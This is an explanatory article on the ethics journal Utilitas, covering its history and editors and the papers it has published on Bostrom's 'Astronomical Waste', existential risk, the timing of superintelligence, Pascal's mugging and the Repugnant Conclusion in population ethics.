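# Utilitas: the journal of utilitarian and consequentialist ethics

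## What is Utilitas, and who has run it?

Utilitas is a peer-reviewed academic journal about utilitarianism and consequentialism, the broader family of moral theories that includes it. The first issue appeared in May 1989. Cambridge University Press now publishes the journal online only, four times a year, and recommends it on its website to economists, political theorists, intellectual historians and legal theorists as well as moral philosophers. Outside academic ethics, Utilitas is probably best known for Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), a paper on how utilitarians should think about the very long future. The journal is currently between editors. It stopped taking new submissions around 1 July 2026 to clear a backlog, as the philosophy news site Daily Nous reported in *Utilitas Pausing Submissions, Bringing on More Editors* (2026).

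A few terms recur in the journal. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of outcomes. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that measures this value by well-being and counts everyone's equally. Neither definition specifies how to compare populations of different sizes. The total view is that one population is better than another if its sum of well-being is greater, so adding a happy life adds value. A person-affecting view is that outcomes matter for how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create a happy life is no loss. When outcomes are uncertain, consequentialists usually reason with expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If every life counts the same, a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has the same expected value as saving five for certain.

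### Two newsletters and a line of Horace

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) and John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) are the classical authors of utilitarianism, and in the 1980s scholars were still publishing the collected editions of both. The Mill team in Toronto produced the Mill News Letter, and the Bentham team in London produced The Bentham Newsletter. As the Mill edition neared completion, its general editor, John M. Robson, agreed with Fred Rosen of the Bentham Project at University College London to combine the two newsletters into a journal.

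Robson and Rosen planned for Robson to edit one issue a year in Toronto and Rosen the other in London, as Rosen recalled in a 1996 *Editorial* written after Robson's death. Illness prevented Robson from doing so, and Rosen edited the journal alone, while Robson read many of the submissions on Mill and sent back long comments.

J. H. Burns, a historian and Bentham scholar, suggested the title, which comes from a line in Horace's *Satires* (I.iii.98) that calls utility "prope mater", more or less the mother, of what is just and fair. Horace was mocking the Stoic doctrine that all wrongs are equally bad, but Bentham credited him with the first allusion to the principle of utility. In the journal's first *Editorial*, Rosen (1989) granted that the two men were arguably not talking about the same thing, and took the title as a commitment to "the widest possible range of topics within utilitarianism".

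The first issue made a modest start on that promise. Most of it still reflected the newsletters, and Rosen kept their bibliographies of Bentham and Mill studies, which were to appear in the second issue of each volume. But at least two articles and several reviews discussed contemporary problems or other thinkers, and the contributions ranged across ethics, law, economic thought and international relations.

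### Three publishers

Utilitas has had three publishers. Oxford University Press published it from 1989 and Edinburgh University Press from 1995, according to Wellcome Collection's catalogue record for *Utilitas*, and Cambridge University Press took over in 2004. A short *Announcement* (2003) at the end of the book reviews gave notice of the change and thanked the Edinburgh staff for nine years' work. Cambridge now hosts the whole back run, and the line "Published online by Cambridge University Press" appears at the foot of every old page, including the editorial of May 1989, which can give the impression that Cambridge has published the journal from the beginning. Bostrom's paper, for example, was published by Edinburgh in 2003, although almost everyone now reads it on Cambridge's site.

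The Wellcome record puts "Sept. 2022" in angle brackets beside Cambridge's name. Cataloguers use these brackets for the date of the issue they had in front of them, but it can be mistaken for the date Cambridge began publishing the journal.

The journal originally published two issues a year, rising to three by 1996 and four since 2006. The last print issue appeared in December 2022. By then fewer than thirty print subscriptions remained, too few to cover the cost of printing, and the journal's editor agreed when Cambridge proposed ending print. Articles are still collected into quarterly issues, but Cambridge first posts each one online in a section called FirstView. A recent paper can therefore have two dates, one for its first appearance and a later one for its issue, and citations vary in which date they give.

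### The editors

| Editor | Institution | In post |
|---|---|---|
| Fred Rosen | University College London | 1989–1996 |
| Roger Crisp | St Anne's College, Oxford | from 1997 |
| Paul Kelly | London School of Economics | between Crisp and Hooker |
| Brad Hooker | University of Reading | 2011–2016 |
| Dale E. Miller | Old Dominion University, Virginia | 2016–2022 |
| Ben Eggleston | University of Kansas | from 2022 |
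| Helen McCabe and Christopher Woodard | University of Nottingham | by July 2024; Woodard's departure announced in 2026 |

Most of these dates come from the editors themselves. In his farewell *Editorial* (1996), Rosen named Crisp as editor from the following year. Hooker's curriculum vitae lists his term as 2011 to 2016, which puts the end of Kelly's at about 2011. LSE's staff profile, *Professor Paul Kelly*, confirms that Kelly edited the journal but gives no dates. Miller began to take over in the spring of 2016 and had full charge by late summer. In *A Letter from the New Editor*, which Cambridge put online on 3 August 2022, Eggleston (2022) thanked his predecessors by name, and his list matches the order above.

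Eggleston's term was short by the journal's standards. By July 2024, Utilitas' *Editorial board* page listed McCabe and Woodard as co-editors. They were the first two people to share the post, though Rosen had once hoped to share it with Robson. Outside reference pages are out of date. *Aims and Scope of Utilitas*, a page for prospective authors by Editage, which sells publication services, still lists Miller as editor-in-chief, although the post has changed hands twice since then.

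For most of its history the journal promoted from within. Rosen had appointed Crisp, Hooker and Kelly as associate editors by 1995, and each later edited the journal. Miller was reviews editor until 2006 and was on the masthead as an associate editor in the last issue of 2012. Former editors also tend to stay on. Utilitas' current *Editorial board* lists Crisp, Kelly, Hooker, Miller and Eggleston as associate editors and Rosen as founding editor. This probably helps to explain why the changes of direction described below were gradual, with each new editor thanking the last and promising continuity. It also kept the group of editors narrow. The first women to hold any editorial role at the journal were Holly Smith, a moral philosopher at Rutgers, and Emmanuelle de Champs, a historian of Bentham's reception in France, who became associate editors in 2019. McCabe is the first woman to edit the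 journal.

It is unclear whether the present co-editors, McCabe and Woodard, are both still in post. Daily Nous reported that Woodard is stepping down and that Cambridge wants to increase the number of editors. In August 2026 the journal's page still listed both. The notice to authors described the journal as "currently between editorial teams", which suggests a larger change than one resignation, though Woodard's is the only announced departure.

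### What counts as a Utilitas paper

The journal's scope has widened once and narrowed once. Rosen argued for widening it in a 1995 *Editorial*, when the journal moved to Edinburgh. He believed that a journal confined to the history of utilitarian thought would not have prospered, and that the history was more interesting when read alongside current debates. He could point to the previous year's volume, which included a discussion of whether utilitarians should give weight to the satisfaction of repugnant desires, and another of infinite utility, the problem that if the future contains endless happiness, adding more does not seem to raise the total.

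Rosen now wanted Utilitas to become a forum for moral and political philosophy generally. Several articles in that same issue, by Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer among others, were by his own account neither about utilitarianism in a narrow sense nor about problems within it. He justified printing them by arguing that nobody would have framed such questions in that way without the utilitarian tradition. A good deal of modern ethics would pass that test, and the special issues of the next two years ranged widely. One covered Mill and his century, including Yen Fu's Chinese translations of Mill. Another assessed Brian Barry's *Justice as Impartiality*, which defends a rival to utilitarianism, and a third dealt with punishment. Crisp (1997), in his first *Editorial*, kept the policy and acknowledged its breadth, saying that he would publish work in the areas where utilitarianism had made a special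 contribution, which meant almost every area.

Miller reversed course twenty years later. In *A Letter from the Editor*, Miller (2017) reaffirmed the journal's "distinctive mission" and asked for papers that engage in some way with the consequentialist tradition, past or present, expressly including papers that attack it. Unrelated papers could still be accepted, but he warned that "the bar will be higher". Miller turned away a fair number of interesting papers on other subjects, enough at first to raise doubt about whether the journal could fill its issues. It always did, and submissions later rose while the share of off-topic papers fell.

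Because the journal welcomes critics, publishing an argument about what utilitarians ought to do does not mean that its editors endorse utilitarianism or that the argument's author is a utilitarian. Some recent papers show that the journal's contents still varied under the narrower policy.

In June 2022 the journal published a study in the history of utilitarianism that examined who wrote *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote in his *Autobiography* that the book was "directly and literally our joint production", his and his wife Harriet Taylor Mill's, more than anything else under his name. Many later readers discounted this as a widower's tribute. Christoph Schmidt-Petri, Michael Schefczyk and Lilly Osburg tested it with stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. The method builds a profile of each candidate from texts of known authorship, mostly from the frequency of very common words,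 which writers hardly control, and compares disputed passages with those profiles. They found evidence that Mill did not write the book alone and that Taylor Mill contributed to the text. However, comparatively little of her own prose survives to build a profile from, and word frequencies are evidence of who worded a sentence, not of who first had the thought.

In the March 2023 issue, Peter Königs asked what the designers of self-driving cars can learn from trolley cases. In these thought experiments, most people find it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push one person off a bridge to save the five. Königs treats this as a paradox with two kinds of solution. Optimists think the differing reactions track a morally relevant difference between the cases, which could then be applied to programming cars, while pessimists think they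 don't. Königs finds such a difference hard to locate and sides with the pessimists. He concludes that engineers should give little weight to gut reactions to particular crashes and rely on more general moral judgements. The disagreement over whether to trust such reactions or general principles is much older than self-driving cars, and readers who put more trust in the reactions will draw the opposite conclusion.

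Alastair Norcross's exchange with four critics, in March 2025, is about moral theory itself. Norcross is the leading defender of scalar utilitarianism, which he set out in his book *Morality by Degrees* (2020). Ordinary utilitarianism holds that the best available act is right and all others are wrong. Norcross holds that acts are only better or worse than their alternatives, and that we have more reason to do the better ones, but that at the fundamental level there is no line between duty and wrongdoing. To see why, suppose morality required people to give away a tenth of their income. Going from nine per cent to ten would then turn a wrong act into a right one, while going from ten to eleven, which does just as much good, would change nothing of moral importance. Any other threshold has the same problem. The usual objection to the scalar view is that a morality without requirements no longer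 guides action. Norcross replies that reasons can guide action without demands.

Other recent papers also cover a wide range of topics. The Philosophy Paperboy, a site that lists new philosophy articles, included "The Definition of Consequentialism: A Survey" and a paper on Mill's passage about pimps and the limits of free speech. Another paper, which Researcher.Life's *Aims and Scope of Utilitas* dates to early 2026, argues that the harm-benefit analysis applied to animal experiments is not utilitarian at all.

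### Getting a paper in

Miller also changed how the journal handles submissions. The managing editor first checks that a paper meets the basic requirements, including length, and then sends the editor a copy without the author's name. The editor uses that copy to decide whether to send the paper to reviewers or return it without review, known as a desk rejection. This is meant to keep the author's reputation from affecting the decision. It falls short of what Miller called true triple-blind review, because the editor may learn who wrote the paper once it has passed this stage.

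In 2017 Miller limited articles to 10,000 words, preferably fewer than 8,000, and discussion notes to 4,500. In 2019 he called the journal "unapologetically quite strict" about length. As of March 2025, the journal's instructions for authors, *Preparing your materials*, gave no word limit, so it is unclear whether Miller's limits still apply. The instructions require an abstract of no more than 150 words and a declaration of competing interests. Authors may not have the same paper under consideration elsewhere, though they may post a preprint. They must declare and describe any use of AI tools, and may not list one as an author.

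For a while the journal decided on papers quickly. In another piece titled *A Letter from the Editor*, Miller (2019) reported receiving 96 articles over twelve months, excluding book reviews and replies. First decisions took just under 27 days on average, and final decisions just over 37. Quick desk rejections lower the average, so an author whose paper went to reviewers should have expected to wait longer than 27 days for a first decision. The acceptance rate was 18.8 per cent, or about eighteen papers if the rate applies to those 96. Miller pointed out that the rate had risen partly because philosophers had learned the journal's scope and stopped sending him papers outside it.

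By the summer of 2026 the journal was no longer fast. Explaining the backlog to Daily Nous, Woodard mentioned the difficulty of combining editorial work with growing academic duties. The site noted recent cuts at Nottingham, where both co-editors work, but did not claim that they caused the backlog. Other journals are under strain too. Douglas Portmore, who sits on Utilitas's editorial committee, wrote in a comment on the report that *Ethics*, a larger and more general journal, had received 378 submissions in the first half of the year and might pass 700 by the end of it. Utilitas received far fewer under Miller, but it also had only one editor to read them all. Cambridge plans to appoint more editors, which suggests that the press thinks the journal has too few. The notice to authors gave no date for reopening.

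## How does "Astronomical Waste" argue that safety comes before speed?

Bostrom begins by observing that the energy of burning stars is going to waste, although an advanced civilisation could support enormous numbers of people with it. Each year's delay in settling space is therefore a loss, which he measures in happy lives that nobody gets to live. He still concludes that utilitarians should care far more about whether humanity settles space than about when.

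The argument rests on six premises:

1. Humanity could one day settle a large region of space and support vast populations there.
2. Those people's lives would, on the whole, be worth living.
3. The total view is correct, and a life counts the same whenever it takes place.
4. Under uncertainty, utilitarians should maximise expected value.
5. A settled future would last for billions of years, while present choices can move its start by years or decades at most.
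6. Present choices can also change the probability that it happens at all.

### Counting the lives

Bostrom takes as his region the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and puts it at about 10^13 stars. He estimates that a civilisation with mature technology could run computers on a star's energy at 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17. The number of simulated people who could exist at once is then:

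10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If a life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss per second is about 3 × 10^28 lives, or 10^29 to the nearest power of ten.

Philosophers dispute whether a simulated mind would have any welfare, and Bostrom gives another estimate that counts only biological humans. It assumes that each star supports 10^10 people, slightly more than now live on Earth. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would prevent over 10^13 lives, more than a thousand times the present world population. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^15, but this doesn't trouble Bostrom because his argument requires only that the number be huge.

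### From speed to safety

Settling space even one second sooner would do more good than any ordinary charity, which seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. But humanity might never settle space, and would then lose all the future lives that settlement would make possible, while a delay would lose only the first few. Bostrom calls a risk existential if it threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

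Suppose humanity has probability p of reaching a settled future that lasts T years, each with value u. The expected value of that future is p × T × u, and a delay of d years reduces T to T − d. If T is a billion years, raising p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 × u, the value of ten million years. That makes up for a delay of ten million years even if success was otherwise almost certain, and nearly twenty million if the odds were even, because delay loses nothing in the cases where humanity would have failed anyway. A utilitarian should therefore accept a ten-year delay if it raises the probability of success by as little as one in a hundred million.

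The value of a year, u, appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels out. The number of stars and the speed of the computers therefore don't affect the choice between speed and safety, though they do matter in comparing existential risk with malaria or poverty. Safety comes first because a billion years is so much longer than any delay people could realistically cause.

### If only existing people count

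The conclusion changes on a person-affecting view, which does not count the trillions of people who might never be born. In the 2003 paper Bostrom considers two cases. If nobody now alive will see the settled future, extinction would take perhaps forty years of life from each living person. That would be a terrible disaster, but comparable in scale to poverty and disease. If some living people might survive to enjoy enormously long lives, they have far more to lose, either through a catastrophe or by dying of old age before the technology arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh safety against speed, since a sixty-year-old cannot wait the ten million years that humanity could.

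In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to quantify this trade-off for AI far more capable than any human. He assumes that people now have forty years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only twenty years, the same formula would put the limit at about 33 per cent.

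Besides comparing launching now with never launching, Bostrom asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In his models, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting gains little if progress is very slow, and the work is soon done if progress is very fast. He often finds it best to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, since researchers can learn most from testing the actual system.

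Bostrom notes that x in the simple model can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would then be acceptable under the model, as long as the other three gained 1,400 years each. Most people would refuse that bargain, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something they care about.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, a position he called abhorrent. Bostrom's claim is narrower. In a preface to the version he posted online, he explained that he had planned to analyse the question from an impersonal perspective too, but left that out for length. He still cites "Astronomical Waste" (2003) for the result that very long delays can be best from that perspective. The advice in the two papers differs mainly because Bostrom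 counts different people in each.

### Tiny probabilities

In expected value reasoning, a large enough prize can outweigh almost any odds. Dylan Balfour (2021) turned this into an objection in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a short dialogue for Utilitas. It adapts an earlier dialogue, also by Bostrom, in which a stranger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. In Balfour's version, the stranger meets Pascal's descendant in a pub and wants a pint.

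The mugger explains that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer is developing the only vaccine, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and, if it is, the brewery story a one-in-a-million chance. The chance that both are true is therefore one in a quadrillion (10^15). If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for the billion years it stays habitable, about ten quadrillion lives would follow, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

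Pascal objects that humanity would almost certainly die out later from some other cause. He puts the chance of that at 99 per cent, which still leaves a tenth of a life, and he pays the mugger. The mugger says a tenth of a life is two hundred days, but by his own figure of 20,000 days to a life it is 2,000.

The mugger then points out that Pascal's problem extends to everything he does, because every act has some tiny chance of destroying humanity. Driving to one grocery shop takes him past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy about to conclude a nuclear peace treaty. Pascal invents an equally far-fetched story about the other shop and hopes that the two cancel out. The mugger replies that they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that with so many lives at stake, the smallest difference outweighs everything else about the shops.

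One possible defence is to treat a claim of influence as less probable the more people it involves. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a rule that sets the chance of someone being able to affect 10^n people at about one in 10^n. The mugger then gains nothing by raising the stakes. But the rule also makes it very improbable that people alive today can affect 10^38 lives, so a utilitarian who adopts it gives up much of Bostrom's case.

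According to the same entry, the mugging does not appear to reduce the value of high-stakes causes, however one responds to it. This is plausible where the probabilities are ordinary. If governments acting together could cut the risk of extinction by a percentage point, the case for doing so would not rest on a tiny probability like the mugger's. A single donor's effect may be closer to one in a billion, which makes the resemblance to the mugging harder to dismiss, though the same is true of one person's part in most collective efforts, including voting.

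### A long and safe future

David Thorstad accepts both the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, and attacks the assumption that the future will be long. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, starts from a simple model in which every century has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. Humanity enjoys a century's value only if it survives that century and all those before it, so the expected value of the future is:

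v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now remove this century's risk entirely and leave the later risks as they are. Each term loses one factor of (1 − r), and the sum becomes:

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

The difference is exactly v, whatever the value of r. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, for example, eliminating this century's risk raises the value of the future from 4v to 5v. If it is 2 per cent, the value rises from 49v to 50v. The gain is one century's worth of value because the risks in later centuries remain.

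Bostrom's argument becomes weaker as the risk increases. In this model, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5v if the risk is 2 per cent, but only 0.05v if it is 20 per cent. The second figure is the value of five years, compared with ten million years in Bostrom's calculation. A ten-year delay could lose more than five years' worth of value, so safety no longer automatically takes priority over speed.

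Thorstad then looks for changes to the model that would restore an astronomical value. Growth in value helps somewhat. If the value of a century rises with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950v when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5v when it is 20 per cent. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century helps less than one might expect, and is worth five-ninths of v when the risk is 20 per cent.

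The most promising change is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table shows his results for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, starting from 20 per cent.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
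| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

For the argument to work, the period of high risk must therefore be short and the safety afterwards nearly complete. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces it only for this weekend and should do a great deal to survive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do.

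Thorstad doubts that such a fall in risk is coming. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future more dangerous still. He argues that the gains in wisdom or unity that some writers hope for are too small. If a country with a twentieth of the world's people joined all the others in a single actor, the population it acted for would grow only twentyfold, far less than the hypothesis requires. Two countries each have more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so their gain would be smaller still.

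He also examines an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers it one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that it makes consumption the source of risk, whereas most people who think existential risk is high blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it.

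*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that risk will never fall to almost nothing. Expected value is an average over possible futures, and the long ones dominate it. If surviving this century has a one per cent chance of leading to a safe billion years, then raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds at least 100,000 years to humanity's expected future. Another forum reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of lasting a billion years.

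This seems to me the central issue, and I find the replies more convincing as long as one per cent is a reasonable figure. But a reader who thinks the chance of lasting safety is one in a billion faces the same problem as in Balfour's pub example.

### Reasons that do not count lives

Some moral theories give future lives no weight of this kind, because they hold that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. On these theories, letting humanity die out would not be wrong if everyone alive agreed to it, since people who never exist cannot be wronged. In their 2020 Utilitas article *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argued in reply that extinction would wrong the dead, because earlier generations gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

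The main example is a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Michael has no duty to help, but once he does, Jeff seems to wrong him by wasting the gift.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), published in the journal's March 2022 issue. She argued that it is unclear what it means to realise the full benefits of a sacrifice, and that the case against extinction assumes without support that bringing people into existence can benefit them. She also denied that the living betray anyone's trust, since trust requires an agreement and nobody can make one with the dead. She thinks that neighbours who are given a million dollars in the hope that they will start a college fund betray nobody if they renovate their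 kitchen instead.

In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard respond that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust, but may be justified in doing so. They argue that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so there need not be a point at which its benefits count as fully realised. They accept that their argument treats a good life as good for the person who gets it, but say the duty is owed to the past people who made the sacrifices, not to the possible people who would enjoy the results. They add that people are grateful to those who prevented nuclear war, even though many of those who are grateful would never have been born if war had come.

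The gratitude example is persuasive, but a duty to the dead is a much weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that the duty's strength depends partly on how much the living must give up, and that nobody must sacrifice more than their benefactor did. The duty gives people a reason to prevent extinction, but not one that outweighs everything else.

### From existential risk to AI

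None of Bostrom's six premises mentions AI. They support prioritizing AI risk only if AI accounts for a large part of existential risk and work on it lowers that risk. Putting AI ahead of other dangers also requires that this work achieve more than the same effort spent on, say, pandemics.

Thorstad reports that people who think existential risk is high attribute most of it to rogue AI and sophisticated bioterrorism. He leaves open whether AI might also end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the remaining risks. If it could, AI would provide the lasting safety that Bostrom's argument depends on, and developing it well would matter a great deal.

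Only some work on AI lowers the risk. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom lists ways even a pause could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous groups or military programmes, or computing power might build up during the pause and make later progress more abrupt.

William MacAskill extends the argument to AI in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which argues for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He suggests that artificial general intelligence may make the present an unusually malleable time, and recommends building up AI safety as a research field. Plant (2023) reviewed the book for Utilitas in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, and wrote that longtermism is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to make AI and MacAskill's other causes the priorities. Plant argued that people already have reason to care about AI, pandemics and war for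 their own sakes, and that a longtermist would need a further argument to rank them first.

Häggström illustrates the first half of Plant's point. At 58, he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and that is enough reason to care about AI safety without any view about distant galaxies. Plant also doubted that anyone can steer the far future. He argued that even if the early abolitionists ended slavery three hundred years sooner, that is a short time compared with the million years in MacAskill's subtitle.

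According to the index RePEc, the journal returned to the subject in March 2026 with B. V. E. Hyde's review of *Essays on Longtermism*. Thorstad edited that collection with Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett.

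## What has Utilitas published on the value of future lives?

Bostrom's figures for lost lives represent a loss of value only if creating happy people makes the world better, as it does on the total view. The standard objection to that view is the Repugnant Conclusion, which Derek Parfit named in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A life's welfare level is a number for how good it is for the person living it, with zero as neither good nor bad. Ten billion people with excellent lives at level 100 have a total welfare of 10^12. A population of 1.1 trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, has a total of 1.1 × 10^12, so it is better on the total view. However happy the ten billion are, a large enough population at level 1 would have a higher total.

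Someone who rejects this can still value a future in which vast numbers of people live well, but they need another way of adding up lives. The alternatives that philosophers have proposed in Utilitas all have problems of their own.

### Reaching the conclusion in small steps

The main argument for accepting the conclusion reaches it through changes that each look like improvements. The first change adds ten billion people at level 60 to the ten billion at level 100, whose lives stay the same. This hardly seems worse, since nobody loses and the newcomers have good lives. The second change puts everyone at level 85. The average rises from 80 to 85 and the inequality disappears, so it is hard to deny that things have improved, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* observes. If every pair of populations is comparable, twenty billion people at 85 are therefore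 better than ten billion at 100. Repeating these changes enough times leads to an enormous population at a level just above zero.

*Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (Tännsjö, 2020) defended a version of this argument in Utilitas, as Tännsjö had in 2002. He argues from how each step affects people. Those who are added are glad to exist, and when welfare is equalized, the worse off gain more than the others lose (25 against 15 in the example above).

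### The statement by 29 authors

Tännsjö was also one of the 29 philosophers and economists who signed *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), which Utilitas put online in April of that year. They held that an approach to population ethics can be adequate even if it entails the Repugnant Conclusion. They added that the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, even though many plausible principles lead to it, and that a theory's other properties also matter and may be decisive. They took no position on whether the conclusion is true, whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour, or whether the total view is correct.

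The authors disagreed about why, and listed five lines of argument:

- Intuitions about the case may be unreliable. People cannot picture a trillion lives, may imagine themselves among the lucky ten billion, and may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one.
- Several formal proofs show that no theory can avoid the conclusion while meeting a short list of plausible conditions. Some authors read these proofs as arguments that the conclusion is true.
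- The enormous population may never be a real option, in which case a theory that entails the conclusion need not recommend anything repugnant in practice.
- "A life worth living" may have no clear meaning before one has decided which populations are better, which would leave the conclusion ill-defined.
- On a person-affecting view, if the two populations have no members in common and level 1 is the best life open to anyone in the larger one, there may be no reason to prefer the smaller.

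The statement supports the total view less than its 29 signatures might suggest, because an author who thinks the conclusion is ill-defined can hardly also think it true. It removes a quick way of dismissing Bostrom's premise but gives no shared reason to accept it. Someone who signed on person-affecting grounds could still deny that failing to create a happy life is a loss.

Zuber and colleagues also mention that theories usually thought to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion run into something similar when new lives join an existing population. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) calls this Repugnant Addition. The average view, for example, ranks populations by their average welfare. If a million people already exist at welfare level zero, adding ten people at level 100 raises the average to just under 0.0010, while adding 1,100 people at level 1 raises it to about 0.0011. The average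 view therefore favours the larger group of barely good lives, much as the total view would. It could favour the smaller group if the existing population were happier, but it doesn't always avoid repugnant results.

Dean Spears, the article's corresponding author, announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* (2021), where several commenters objected to the format. One agreed with every claim but thought the journal would not have published the piece without so many distinguished names on it, and cited the philosopher Agnes Callard's argument that philosophers should not petition one another. One complaint was that nobody had surveyed the field, so thirty equally prominent people might have been willing to sign an article arguing the opposite. Another was that the article criticised the direction of research without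 showing what better research would look like.

Spears replied that the article takes a substantive position, and that joint statements are common among the economists and climate researchers who also work on population. Other commenters defended repeating old arguments that a field has ignored. A list of signatures is weak evidence about ethics, and the critics are right to worry that it could discourage a junior researcher with a new idea about the conclusion. But the arguments were already in print, and their strength doesn't depend on who signed. Parfit had come to agree with part of this late in life. He called his earlier reasoning a mistake, saying that one cannot reject strong arguments just by calling their conclusions implausible.

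### Raising the bar for a good life

Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up the results. If the critical level is 10, the ten billion people at level 100 contribute 90 each, for a total of 9 × 10^11. The 1.1 trillion people at level 1 contribute −9 each, for a total of −9.9 × 10^12, so the smaller population is now far better.

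The drawback is that adding a life worth living can make the world worse. Ten billion people in torment at level −100 would score −1.1 × 10^12, which is higher than the score of the 1.1 trillion people whose lives are slightly good. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion.

Williamson (2021), in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, added a dilemma about animals, finding serious problems whether one critical level applies to every species or each species has its own. For example, with a single level of 10, a contented mouse whose life never rises above level 5 makes the world worse by existing. Some defenders set a higher level for humans because humans can care about their own past and future. But if the level for mice is zero, a trillion mice at level 1 score 10^12 and outrank the ten billion excellent human lives. Williamson calls this the animal repugnant conclusion.

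Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, proved that if the critical level for humans is higher than the one for animals and neither is negative, the conclusion follows only when the animal level is exactly zero. They also showed that a similar conclusion is much harder to avoid. If the critical level for mice is 2, for example, enough mice at welfare level 3 outrank any number of flourishing humans. Setting the animal level above the human level would prevent this, but a human life would then count for more than an animal's at the same welfare, which needs a justification.

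With a critical level, Bostrom's argument requires future lives to be better than merely worth living, but their number matters no less. If the critical level is 10, a future with 10^23 people at welfare level 50 has vast value, while one with the same number at level 5 is a vast loss.

### Leaving the level vague

A critical level well above zero also has trouble with bad lives. If the level is 10, ten billion people at −100 score −1.1 × 10^12, while 1.1 trillion people at −1 score about −1.2 × 10^13. The agonising lives therefore rank above the larger number of barely bad ones, a mirror image of the Repugnant Conclusion. A level well below zero avoids this result but brings back the Repugnant Conclusion itself.

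The philosopher John Broome proposed that the critical level is indeterminate. If it lies somewhere between −10 and 10, with no fact about exactly where, then neither conclusion is definitely true. Johan Gustafsson's "The Disjunctive Repugnant Conclusion", which RePEc lists in the December 2025 issue, argues that this is not enough, because every precise level leads to one conclusion or the other, so at least one of them is true wherever the level lies. In Gustafsson's view, a theory that definitely implies one of two repugnant conclusions is still repugnant, even if nobody can say which one it implies.

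He prefers a critical range. On this view, adding a life whose welfare falls between −10 and 10 makes the new population incomparable with the old one, meaning neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. Both repugnant conclusions are then false. The view also blocks the step-by-step argument, which requires every pair of populations to be comparable.

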